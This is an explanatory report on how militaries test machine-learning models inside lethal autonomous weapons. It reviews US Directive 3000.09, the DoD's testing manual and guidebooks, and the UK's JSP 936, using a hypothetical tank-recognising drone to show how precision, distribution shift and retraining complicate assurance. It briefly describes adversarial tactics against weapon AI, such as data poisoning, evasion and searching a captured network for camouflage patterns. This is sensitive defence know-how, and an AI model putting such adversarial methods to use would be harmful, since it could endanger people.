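# Testing machine-learning models for lethal autonomous weapons: the published guidance and its gaps

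## What it means to test a learned model inside a weapon

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets, including people, without further action by an operator. Governments argued for more than ten years over how to describe such weapons. In September 2026, a group of experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to describe them as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries accepted the text. As the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon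 Systems* (2026), the wording could cover a loose network of sensors, software and launchers whose parts swap roles from one attack to the next, and a tester of such a network would have no fixed object to test.

The agreed text is not law. In November 2026 the treaty's members failed to authorise negotiations on a binding agreement, with the United States and Russia among the objectors, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The draft of the September text already included provisions on testing in realistic and variable environments. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, urged governments to keep them in its *Working Paper Submitted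 to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), along with a requirement that the weapon's identification, selection and engagement of targets be adequately predictable and reliable.

### Autonomy and machine learning

Militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often under human supervision, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Many of the older ones contain no machine learning. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s, selects and attacks radar transmitters on its own. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) still classes it with conventional weapons because its tracking functions are simple enough for people to predict its behaviour.

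Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, which then carries it out without outside control. Machine learning is a way of making software in which engineers fit a mathematical function to data instead of writing the rules themselves. The fitted function is the model. Either autonomy or machine learning can exist without the other. For example, software that sorts aerial photographs for a human analyst may be built entirely with machine learning and have no autonomy.

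The difference affects what testers measure. The US Department of Defense, which has also styled itself the Department of War since September 2025, published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in 2025. The guidebook uses measures of performance for the AI component and measures of effectiveness for the autonomous system. Measures of performance assess how well the component does its own job, while measures of effectiveness assess whether the whole system accomplishes the mission. Good component performance does not guarantee that the system will accomplish its mission, and this accounts for much of the difficulty in testing these weapons.

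### A model that recognises vehicles

A hypothetical attack drone flies to an assigned area, uses a camera to look for armoured vehicles, and strikes them. Its developers first specify the conditions it must work in, including the terrain, months of the year, flying height, amount of smoke, types of vehicle and kinds of camouflage. This stated range of places, weather, sensors, targets and enemy behaviour is the drone's operating envelope.

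Next they choose a model, usually a neural network, which is a function with millions of adjustable numbers. Usually somebody else has already fitted the network to everyday photographs, and it is small enough to run on the drone's processor. Then they collect data, perhaps tens of thousands of aerial pictures in which people have drawn a box around every vehicle and labelled it "armoured" or "other". During training, a program repeatedly runs the pictures through the network, compares the output with the labels, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Nobody specifies that a tank has tracks and a turret. The training procedure will pick up whatever separates the two labels in those particular pictures, including coincidences. For example, if most of the tanks in the collection stand on mud, the network will treat mud as evidence of a tank.

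The developers test the trained model on labelled pictures that they kept out of training, called the held-out test set. They do this because a large network can memorise the labels of its training pictures and still do badly on new ones.

The model can misclassify a vehicle in two ways. It can label a tractor or a bus "armoured", which is a false positive, or fail to give a tank that label, which is a false negative. In the drone, a false negative means a missed target, and soldiers may die as a result. A false positive can lead to a wrongful engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the system's users did not intend to attack or had no permission to attack. The legal duty to spare civilians then becomes relevant as well.

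Two ratios summarise these errors. Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that really are armoured:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Recall is the share of armoured vehicles that the model flags:

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose the model scores 98% precision and 96% recall on a held-out set of 1,000 vehicles, half of them armoured. An engineer would call that a strong result. Now suppose the same model is used over a supply road where one vehicle in a hundred is armoured, and its error rate for each type of vehicle stays the same.

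| | Held-out test set | Supply road |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles | 500 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 500 | 9,900 |
| Armoured vehicles flagged | 480 | 96 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 10 | 198 |
| Recall | 96% | 96% |
| Precision | 98% | 33% |

Because the traffic has changed, two thirds of the vehicles the drone would now attack are the wrong ones, even though the model is no worse than before.

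Developers can partly control this trade-off. The network gives each vehicle a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a vehicle counts as armoured. Raising the threshold usually reduces false positives but misses more tanks, so a pair of precision and recall figures describes a model at only one threshold. The scores may also be misleading. A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the vehicles scored at 0.9 are armoured. (Operators are also called well calibrated when their trust in the system matches its real reliability.) Calibration measured on the balanced test set would not hold on the supply road, for the same reason that precision did not.

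Researchers commonly compare models by running all of them on one public collection of pictures, called a benchmark, and ranking them by a single score. A ranking is easy to produce and helps a developer draw up a shortlist, but it is weak grounds for choosing a model for a weapon. The score is typically an average in which labelling a bus as a tank may count no more than labelling a van as a car, and the top few models may differ by less than chance variation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe another problem, caused by repeated tuning. In their example, developers train a weapon on many kinds of landscape but validate it only in temperate Europe. Repeated adjustment fits the model to the European test conditions, and it performs worse elsewhere even though the training data covered those places.

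All of these figures depend on the test pictures resembling, in content and in proportion, the pictures that the camera will deliver in use. Engineers call it distribution shift when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained and tested on. The supply road is a mild case, because only the mix of vehicles changed. A change in how things look can reduce performance more. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use the term "brittleness" for the often rapid drop in performance outside the training data, which can follow from variations that a person would think irrelevant. In one of their scenarios, a targeting model trained on forest terrain misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Testing it on held-out pictures from the same forest would not reveal this problem.

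### How militaries test a weapon

In weapons testing, test and evaluation means running a system under chosen conditions and judging from the results whether it meets its requirements. Verification checks whether the system matches its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. A system can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification doesn't describe what users need.

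Normally, officials first set out what the weapon must do. Engineers then carry out developmental testing, trying out parts and prototypes to find faults while there is still time to fix them. In operational testing, the soldiers who will use the weapon try it in realistic conditions before it is fielded. US rules add live-fire testing and call for developmental testers to start work while officials are still writing the requirements, so that each requirement can be measured in a test. Senior officials then decide whether to field the weapon. For autonomous weapons, a separate policy, Directive 3000.09, adds further reviews.

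For the drone, the held-out test is one early step in developmental testing. The model must then be combined with a camera, a tracker that follows each vehicle from picture to picture, a navigation system, and a rule that decides when to strike. The Department of Defense compares an AI component to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test separately before installation and keep testing in flight. It also warns that delay, noise or miscalibration in one part can cause growing problems in the others, and that tests with ideal inputs lead people to overestimate what a system can do. On the drone, the camera shakes, pictures arrive late, and the tracker may move a tank's label to a lorry passing in front of it.

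Integration also changes what counts as an error. The held-out test scored single pictures, but a drone's camera may take thirty a second, and the strike rule has to combine their scores. A rule that fires on the first score above the threshold gives each passing bus many chances to be mistaken for a target. Requiring ten high scores in a row is safer, but by less than multiplying the ten error rates would suggest, because ten pictures of the same bus in the same light are likely to produce the same mistake. Precision and recall on photographs therefore do not convert directly into a rate of wrongful engagements per flight, and testers have to measure that rate with the whole system.

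### Why a learned model fits badly

Verification needs a specification, and there is no detailed one for the learned model at the centre of this drone. A tester can check that a fuze arms 200 metres from the launcher, but nobody can write down what an armoured vehicle looks like in pixels, which is why the developers used machine learning. They can require 95% recall, but that figure is meaningless until someone specifies which images it applies to.

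Behaviour is hard to specify even when the task looks simple. The Department of Defense gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to pick up a tool and avoid everything else. Some teams write detailed rules that contradict each other or depend on a list of objects that can never be complete. For example, an arm that must not touch objects cannot grasp a tool. Other teams delete every statement about behaviour except the overall aim, because they consider the rest untestable, and this leaves the designer with too little guidance.

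A tester who distrusts the requirements for ordinary software can at least read the code. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Pentagon by the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argued that reading the code does not work for complex autonomous systems. Nobody can follow such software line by line, and there are too many possible combinations of inputs, memory contents and mission to try them all. Testing a few thousand at random does not solve the problem, because a random sample supports conclusions about the whole only if the tester knows how often each situation will occur in use. For these systems that is usually unknown, even before an enemy interferes. Sparrow and colleagues see no new testing problem in simpler automatic systems such as anti-lock brakes, which compare a sensor reading with a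 threshold.

They conclude that pass-or-fail results from whole missions cannot establish that a system's decisions are dependable. Testers also need instruments inside the system that show where a decision went wrong. If the drone strikes a tractor, the cause could be a dirty lens, a wrong label from the network, a tracking error or a flawed strike rule, and each needs a different repair.

Retraining a model to fix one weakness can create another. Suppose a drone's model does poorly in desert trials, and the developers add desert pictures and retrain it. A fix to ordinary software changes a few lines, and testers can often concentrate on what those lines affect. Retraining can change numbers throughout the network, so the new model may do better in the desert and worse in the forest. The earlier forest results apply only to the old model, so testers have to repeat the forest trials. The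 Department of Defense allows for weekly or even daily software updates, and it acknowledges a conflict between the speed of testing and its quality.

Any fault that remains after testing is also likely to be in every copy. Machines with the same design and training tend to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment, whereas human crews make different mistakes from one another. Sparrow and colleagues raise the possibility of such failures across an entire force.

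Engineers have two partial answers. The first is an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence can come from analysis, simulation and design records as well as trials. Sparrow and colleagues cite the precedent of explosives, which militaries field after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure typically below one in a million, far too low for trials alone to demonstrate. The second is runtime assurance, which uses a simpler, checkable monitor to override or stop a complex component when it leaves set limits. On the drone, a short conventional program could block the warhead outside a boundary on the map or after a fixed time. Testers can check that program thoroughly, but it cannot protect a bus inside the boundary, because only the network can tell a bus from a tank.

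### The conditions of war

Makers of self-driving cars struggle with many of these problems too. Six conditions set a weapon apart or make its case harder:

- The enemy adapts: crews will add camouflage, build decoys and look for small changes in a vehicle's appearance that alter the model's label, so a test result can go out of date soon after the weapon's first use.
- Data are scarce, since an army may have only a handful of pictures of its opponent's newest vehicles, and developers who fill the gap with synthetic images have to guess at what they lack.
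- The harm is irreversible, which rules out the common commercial practice of releasing a product early and correcting its errors as users report them.
- Communications fail, because an opponent can jam or falsify the data link that would carry a correction or an order to abort.
- No operator stands between the model's label and the strike to notice that the "tank" is pulling a plough.
- Secrecy keeps test data and results from outside researchers who might find the faults, and parts of a single weapon may carry different levels of classification, which makes it harder to test them together.

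## United States defence guidance on choosing, building and testing models

The US armed services and the rest of the Department of Defense must follow two documents: Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons generally, and a manual on the operational testing of systems that contain AI. Non-binding guidebooks advise engineers and testers on how to build and test these systems. The two binding documents specify who must approve a weapon and what kinds of evidence those people need, but neither sets a numerical limit on how often a weapon may attack the wrong target. Each programme, meaning the government office and contractors that develop a particular weapon, must set that limit itself.

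### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, and its latest revision as of March 2026 dated from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reported that the update was still pending in late July.

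The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not. The hypothetical drone is therefore autonomous. A missile that homes in on one tank an operator has chosen is semi-autonomous, even if the same neural network steers both weapons.

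Both kinds of weapon must go through "rigorous" verification and validation and "realistic" developmental and operational testing. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts and takes practicable countermeasures. They must also show that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or request instructions from the operator. A held-out test set cannot provide this confidence on its own, because its images do not show anyone trying to deceive the particular drone being tested.

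The definition of failure covers coding errors, malfunctions, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. If the drone attacks an inflatable tank, its developers must therefore count the mistake as a failure in their results, even though the enemy caused it. The department calls a wrongful engagement an "unintended engagement", which includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

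The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The clarification is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires produces no false positives, but the department does not define an acceptable level. The directive comes closest to setting a threshold when it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". In 2023, therefore, the department still regarded a minimum standard as something to be worked out. The under secretary also oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of these weapons, but for the AI elements the corresponding duty covers only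 requirements for putting the department's ethical principles for AI into practice.

Two testing rules are hard to reconcile when the weapon contains a learned model. Testers must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new input data, and must check after any change that critical safety features have not degraded. With a neural network, reprogramming usually means retraining, after which testers have to repeat earlier trials. A team might retrain a drone's model in two days and then need months to show that the drone is still safe. The Department of Defense calls for automated tools and simulation wherever feasible, which shortens the retesting.

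The rules on updates also use terms from conventional control software. They refer to a weapon's operating states, which for the drone might be searching, tracking and attacking, and to a matrix that describes how the weapon moves between them. New or revised states need additional tests, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. Retraining the network can change which vehicles the drone attacks without adding a state or changing the matrix. The general duty to give any change "appropriate" testing would still apply, but someone would have to decide what testing is appropriate.

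### Senior review

Besides testing, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are approvers at both stages. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

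At the earlier review, the officials look mainly at designs and plans. They verify that the design leaves commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the target-selection logic and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. They also verify that there is a test plan with a standard consistent with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. The final model may not exist yet, and the officials have no test results for it.

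Before officials approve a weapon for fielding, the services must also have demonstrated that operators can use it with appropriate care, and a monitoring regime must be in place to catch changes in the environment, the data inputs or the way people use the weapon. The officials verify that the tests "assess" performance and reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action. A test can meet that requirement even if it finds that the weapon performs poorly. The officials may then refuse approval, but the directive does not set a score below which they must do so.

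Several classes of weapon are exempt from this review but must still meet the testing rules. They include purely semi-autonomous weapons, weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, and some defensive weapons that attack only objects under an operator's supervision, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles or a weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, but it removes the senior officials who would have checked the results. The defence authorisation act for 2026 contains a section on notification of these waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

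An approved weapon must return for review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. A drone approved for temperate Europe would probably need new approval for the desert. It is less clear whether a retrained network counts as a substantially different algorithm. Testers could compare the old and new versions on the same scenes and count how many decisions change, but the directive contains no such measure.

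The directive gives little guidance on which model to choose. The closest it comes is requiring appropriate technologies and data sources that are transparent to the relevant personnel, who must also be able to audit and explain them. A short list of handwritten rules easily meets this requirement, but a vision network with a hundred million parameters does not, at least if an explanation has to trace why the network classified a tractor as a tank. However, the Department of Defense does not rule out any type of model, so a team could argue that good records of the training data and test results are a sufficient explanation.

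### The operational testing manual

The director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees the testing of major weapons in realistic conditions, issued the second binding document, a manual, in December 2024. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers, like the drone's pictures. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a sequence of actions by trial and reward, and generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots. The department intends to add them when test procedures mature. A team that used reinforcement learning to teach the drone its attack runs would still have to satisfy the directive, but the manual has no procedures for doing so.

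The manual's most specific instructions concern data. Developers and testers must maintain four separate collections:

| Dataset | What it is for | Where the examples come from | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developers |
| Validation | Checking progress and adjusting the training settings | The same population as the training data | Developers |
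| Test | Finding the capabilities and limits of the finished model | Possibly the same population again | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judging performance in operational conditions | Existing military scenarios, with familiar, unfamiliar and faulty inputs | Testers only |

Ordinary machine-learning practice often uses only the first three sets in the table. The fourth, the independent set, addresses the problem that Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe, in which repeated tuning fits a model to its test conditions. The testing agency withholds this set from the developers, with help from a "trusted agent" whom the programme appoints. The set must share no examples with the other three, represent the operational environment, and include examples from outside the training distribution. It is also supposed to grow over time.

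This rule is strong by commercial standards, but it leaves gaps. A programme could put one video frame in the training set and another, taken a tenth of a second later and showing the same tank on the same mud, in the independent set without breaking the ban on shared examples. Splitting the data by flight, or by place and season, would be safer. Keeping the independent set secret also becomes less effective over time. Each time testers report that the model failed on snow, the developers learn something about the hidden set and will add snow to the training data. This improves the weapon but makes the next score on the same set less informative, so testers need to refresh the set with new scenes as well as enlarge it.

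Mixing ordinary and unusual examples also makes a single score hard to interpret. If a fifth of the independent set shows vehicles under heavy smoke, the overall score measures performance for a conflict in which smoke is that common. Testers can avoid this by reporting each condition separately and combining the results only when they have an estimate of how common each condition will be.

### Metrics and test coverage

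The manual requires each programme's test strategy to include accuracy, precision and recall, and a plan for deriving further metrics that suit the mission. Accuracy, which the Department of Defense defines as the percentage of a model's predictions that are correct, is the least useful of the three for a weapon. On the balanced held-out set of 1,000 vehicles, the hypothetical drone labelled 970 correctly, an accuracy of 97%. Over the supply road it would label 9,798 of 10,000 correctly, or 98%. Its accuracy stays high because most vehicles on the road are civilian and it labels nearly all of them correctly, but its precision falls from 98% to 33%. A programme that set its pass mark in terms of accuracy would pass this drone.

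The documents neither require nor prevent that mistake. The manual allows developers to repeat the training phase until the model meets the programme's own performance requirements. It sets no minimum for precision, recall or wrongful engagements.

The guidance asks testers to define what would make a test adequate. It also suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how well they match the place where the model will be used. The test data should match combinations of conditions as well as individual ones. A test set might contain many pictures with snow and many with smoke but none with both, and a model that copes with each separately may fail when they occur together.

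Combinatorial testing, one of the techniques the manual names, deals with such interactions systematically. Suppose the operating envelope has six conditions, such as season, height and smoke, with four settings each. That makes 4,096 combinations, too many to fly, but a few dozen well-chosen flights can include every possible pair of settings at least once. These flights expose failures that depend on two conditions but can miss those that depend on three. They also cover only the listed conditions, so they give no assurance about the sun's angle if nobody listed it.

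The manual also recommends fuzz testing, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, and differential testing, which runs several similar systems on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. Differential testing needs no labels, so a team could run three networks over a million unlabelled pictures and have people examine only those on which the networks disagree. But networks trained on the same pictures will share some errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

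### The model inside the weapon

Most of the manual's remaining requirements follow from the fact that a weapon contains more than a model. Testers must evaluate the model together with the other components, the operators and any other models on board. They must also consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model for different hardware. For example, a small drone's processor may be unable to run the network as trained, so engineers store the network's numbers less precisely or remove some of them. The compressed network can make mistakes that the original did not, so test results for the original may not apply to it.

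Training also has a random element, so the same pictures can produce a different model on each run. The Department of Defense tells testers to account for this and to record when, how and how often models are trained, including during the test. Without that record, a test report may combine results from several models under one name.

For live-fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality, the manual requires testers to try to defeat the AI through data poisoning (tampering with training or test data), interrogation (querying the system to learn about it), evasion (deceiving it into a wrong result) and extraction of information. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone can do much of this without time pressure. Engineers could run pictures of painted tanks through the captured network to search for a pattern that hides a tank, and the pattern might then work against every drone with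 the same software.

Under the manual, testers also assess whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Nobody can react once a drone has lost its data link, so the commander needs to be able to predict before launch where it will go wrong. To assess this, testers would have to ask for those predictions in advance and compare them with the results.

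All this depends on access to the model and its data. The manual makes the programme manager responsible for giving testers the training data, the model's technical specifications and the associated data rights. It also calls for contracts to cover the model's structure, its trained parameters and the settings used in training. A vendor may regard all of these as trade secrets. If the vendor withholds the training data, testers cannot confirm that the independent test set shares no examples with it. Two short documents summarise other information about the data and the model. A data card describes a dataset's collection, labelling and intended use, and a model card gives a model's intended uses, its limits and its performance under various conditions.

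After a system is fielded, testers must support monitoring that can detect drift in the incoming data, raise an alert or disengage the system, and restore an earlier version if problems appear. The director of operational testing can approve exceptions to the manual for programmes on the office's oversight list.

### Bringing testers in early

The two binding documents mainly set out what evidence must exist before and after fielding, while the advisory guidebooks give more guidance on how to produce it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are unpredictable, can shift with tiny changes in the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data. The models are often opaque and have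 many parameters. Testers therefore have trouble generalising from tested cases to untested ones, and rapid updates make this harder.

The guidance's main practical recommendation is that testers join while researchers are still experimenting, before there is a finished product and often before there is a formal programme. If testers arrive after training, they may find that nobody recorded which flight each picture came from, which makes it hard to assemble a clean independent test set. Joining early also lets testers check the requirements. The Department of Defense wants them to ensure that a requirement is testable in principle and that someone could build a workable test programme around it. For example, a limit of one wrongful engagement in 100,000 flights is clear, but no army will fly enough trials to check it directly.

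Testers who work beside the developers from early on learn which scenes the model handles badly, but they may also come to share the developers' view of which failures matter, or accidentally reveal what the final test will include. The manual's data rules help to limit these risks by having different people hold the independent test set, so the team can get early advice from testers and an independent judgement at the end.

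The department calls its general approach "developmental test and evaluation as a continuum". Evidence builds up from the earliest design work, through simulation and prototypes, to use in the field, rather than coming from a series of separate test events. This suits software that changes often, but evidence accumulates only if the system stays the same in the relevant respects. For example, if the drone had flown 600 hours over twelve retrained versions of its network, those hours would be little evidence of how the twelfth version performs unless somebody showed that it behaves like the other eleven in those respects.

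The guidebook also recommends supplementing physical testing with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has certain properties. For an image network, a typical proof shows that no change in the brightness of one picture, up to a stated limit, will alter its label. This covers infinitely many variants of the picture, which no set of trials could do. However, the proof applies only to that picture and to changes in brightness, and it does not establish that the original label was right. Proving that the network recognises tanks in general would require a mathematical definition of how a tank looks. Formal methods are better suited to the conventional parts of the drone, such as the program that blocks the warhead outside a boundary.

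### Handwritten rules and learned models

The February guidebook distinguishes sharply between machine learning and "procedural AI", in which programmers write the rules. It describes procedural AI as "just software" that presents nothing new to testers. This appears to favour handwritten rules wherever they are adequate. The drone's developers cannot write rules for recognising a tank, but they can write the rule for when to strike, then test it by established methods.

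The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook of September 2025 has a wider scope. It covers systems whose decisions come from "complex programming rules" as well as from machine learning, but not automatic systems without complex rules. This is closer to the position of Sparrow and colleagues, who doubted that anyone can follow the code of a complex autonomous system line by line. The two guidebooks differ partly because they address different questions. Handwritten rules remove the difficulty of knowing what a network has learned, but it is still hard to anticipate every situation that a machine will meet when no operator is in control. A team that replaces a learned strike rule with two thousand handwritten ones may therefore gain little.

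### Thirteen challenges and their methods

The autonomy guidebook lists 13 specific challenges, which concern requirements, test infrastructure, personnel, exploitable vulnerabilities, safety, ethics, data, teamwork between people and machines, black-box components, changing missions, dynamic learning, test adequacy and coverage, and integration with other systems. It also describes two broader difficulties, which are moving to continuous testing and testing a machine that has to observe, interpret, decide and act for itself. The guidebook describes more than two dozen methods, from ways of writing requirements to ways of analysing results, and a table matches the challenges with methods so that a team can look up what might help with its problem. The guidebook is advice for government test teams and does not assign duties to anyone.

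The black-box component, whose inner workings testers cannot interpret, is the most awkward entry for a weapon built around a neural network. The Department of Defense warns that such components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". Its methods include cognitive instrumentation and code isolation. Cognitive instrumentation is the kind of internal monitoring that Sparrow and colleagues call for. Instruments on the drone could show that the network was at fault for a wrong strike, but not why it gave the tractor a high score. Code isolation separates critical software from the rest, which limits the damage by preventing a fault in the recognition software from corrupting the program that controls the warhead.

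Dynamic learning is the problem of a system that keeps changing as it learns. Test results apply to the system as it was on the day of the test, and a drone that adjusts its own network after every flight soon differs from the version tested. An enemy could also influence what it learns, for instance by repeatedly showing it disguised tanks. The guidebook's methods include continuous testing and testing after acceptance. For most purposes, a weapons team has the simpler option of freezing the model before the test and changing it only through numbered releases, though this slows the response when the enemy adapts.

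Besides checklists of conditions, the guidebook's methods for coverage include automated outlier search and boundary testing, in which software looks for unusual results and for the conditions where performance starts to degrade. A program might run the drone through 50,000 simulated missions and find that it begins to confuse buses with tanks once smoke reaches a certain density. Testers can then concentrate live trials near that density, where they learn the most from each flight. The guidebook also lists automatic domain randomisation, which varies simulated scenes at random so that neither training nor testing depends on one particular look.

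Searches of this kind are good at finding faults but give poor estimates of how often they will occur, because the share of runs that fail depends on how heavily the search was directed towards failures. To estimate a rate, testers need a separate sample that reflects expected use. Both the search and the sample also depend on the simulator. If simulated smoke hides heat in a way that real smoke does not, the dangerous smoke density will be different in the field.

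Several methods in the guidebook can help set a pass mark. They include human performance standards, task-by-task certification, and curves that track performance growth and remaining risk. A human standard is appealing because it replaces an arbitrary number with a comparison. Under such a standard, the drone passes if it misidentifies no more vehicles than trained crews do in the same trial. However, comparing averages can mislead because copies of one network tend to fail together more than crews do. A crew that is unsure can also hold fire and look again. A fair comparison would account for how errors cluster and let both the drone and the crews decline to shoot.

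Task-based certification would let a commander use the drone for some jobs before others. The drone might qualify to follow armoured vehicles on open roads long before it qualifies to attack them in a village. This approach suits a network because its performance varies with conditions, provided the certificate lapses when the developers retrain it.

### Guidance for lethal autonomous weapons in particular

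The department's own guidebooks cover AI and autonomy in every military role. In April 2025, the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published a guidebook specifically on LAWS. The guidebook, by Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice, covers how to develop and test these weapons in ways that promote trustworthiness.

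The centre's name refers to trust that matches a system's real reliability, so evaluators need to test people's trust as well as the machine. Testing the machine alone would show that precision over a supply road is 33%, but not that a commander who had seen the 98% figure from the held-out set was about to launch forty drones over that road. Too little trust is also harmful if soldiers leave a reliable weapon unused and take greater risks themselves. CaTE has also published a report on data curation, the work of selecting, labelling and maintaining the data a model depends on.

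A tool from the same institute, MLTE, helps teams test a model against the requirements of the system that will contain it. Suppose the network with the best recall takes a fifth of a second to process a picture, and the drone's camera delivers thirty pictures a second. The network can process only five of them. Vehicles move between those five, the tracker confuses one vehicle with another, and the complete drone does worse than it would with a faster, slightly less accurate network. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, testing against system requirements includes limits on time, memory and power in the comparison from the start.

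### Choosing between candidate models

The binding documents contain much more guidance on testing a model than on choosing one. They do not rank types of network or restrict the use of third-party models trained on everyday photographs. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for 2026 requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it already uses and guidelines for buying future ones.

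The manual's data rules do supply the means for a sounder choice than a leaderboard allows. Suppose a team trains ten networks that are equally good, each with a true recall of 95%, and tests them on 500 armoured vehicles. Chance alone gives each measured figure a standard error of about one percentage point:

standard error = √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0097

If the networks' errors are independent, the highest-scoring of the ten will typically reach about 96.5% by luck. The team will choose that one and overstate its recall. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates. To avoid it, the team can choose a network on the shared test set and have the testing agency score that network once on the independent set. The manual's two separate test sets make this possible, but the manual does not require a programme to use them in that order or to report how many candidates it tried.

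### Rules for employment

Testers also need to know how commanders will use the weapon, because every figure they measure depends on it. The directive requires commanders to use a weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and certification, and leaves the services and the Joint Chiefs to write the employment concepts and doctrine. In *A Human-Centric Framework* (US Army War College, 2026), Deveraux urges the department to codify a framework for employing LAWS, based on certification, authority, restriction and accountability. Deveraux applies it to three kinds of mission: attacks on critical targets, protection, and denial of terrain to an enemy.

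The choice of mission can matter more than the choice of model, because the drone's precision depends on what share of the vehicles it meets are armoured. In a valley that civilians have left, precision could be close to the 98% measured in the held-out test, but in a busy town it could be far lower. A programme cannot build a representative test set without knowing which mission its weapon is for, and if the certificate does not name the mission, the commander has to guess which figure applies.

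## Guidance from other militaries and from civil safety standards

The United Kingdom also has binding rules for testing military AI and leaves each project to set its own pass mark. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to everything from personnel software to weapons. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. The directive covers reinforcement learning and large language models, which the US operational testing manual leaves out, so a British team that used reinforcement learning to train the hypothetical drone's attack runs would have rules to follow.

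The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished when the directive came out. A second part contains the toolkit for rating ethical risk but is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has also published a practitioners' handbook that follows the directive, according to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*. In *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025), the UK Ministry of Defence described its adoption of responsible AI as being at a "formative stage". Each defence organisation now has a senior officer who signs an annual statement on its use of AI, but these officers do not test or certify systems.

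### How the British rules set a standard

The ministry requires a project to define performance targets for the conditions of use and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. It declined to write a scale of dependability. The people who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. If AI replaces an existing system or a human decision, the project must consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the project may aim for AI that is "globally at least equivalent", meaning no worse overall than what it replaces.

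Comparing total mistakes can hide a change in who gets hurt. Suppose crews in a trial wrongly attack ten lorries and no ambulances, while the drone wrongly attacks four lorries and three ambulances. The drone makes fewer mistakes overall and would pass the test, although few commanders would accept it. A project can prevent this by setting a separate target for each type of protected vehicle, but the ministry does not require this.

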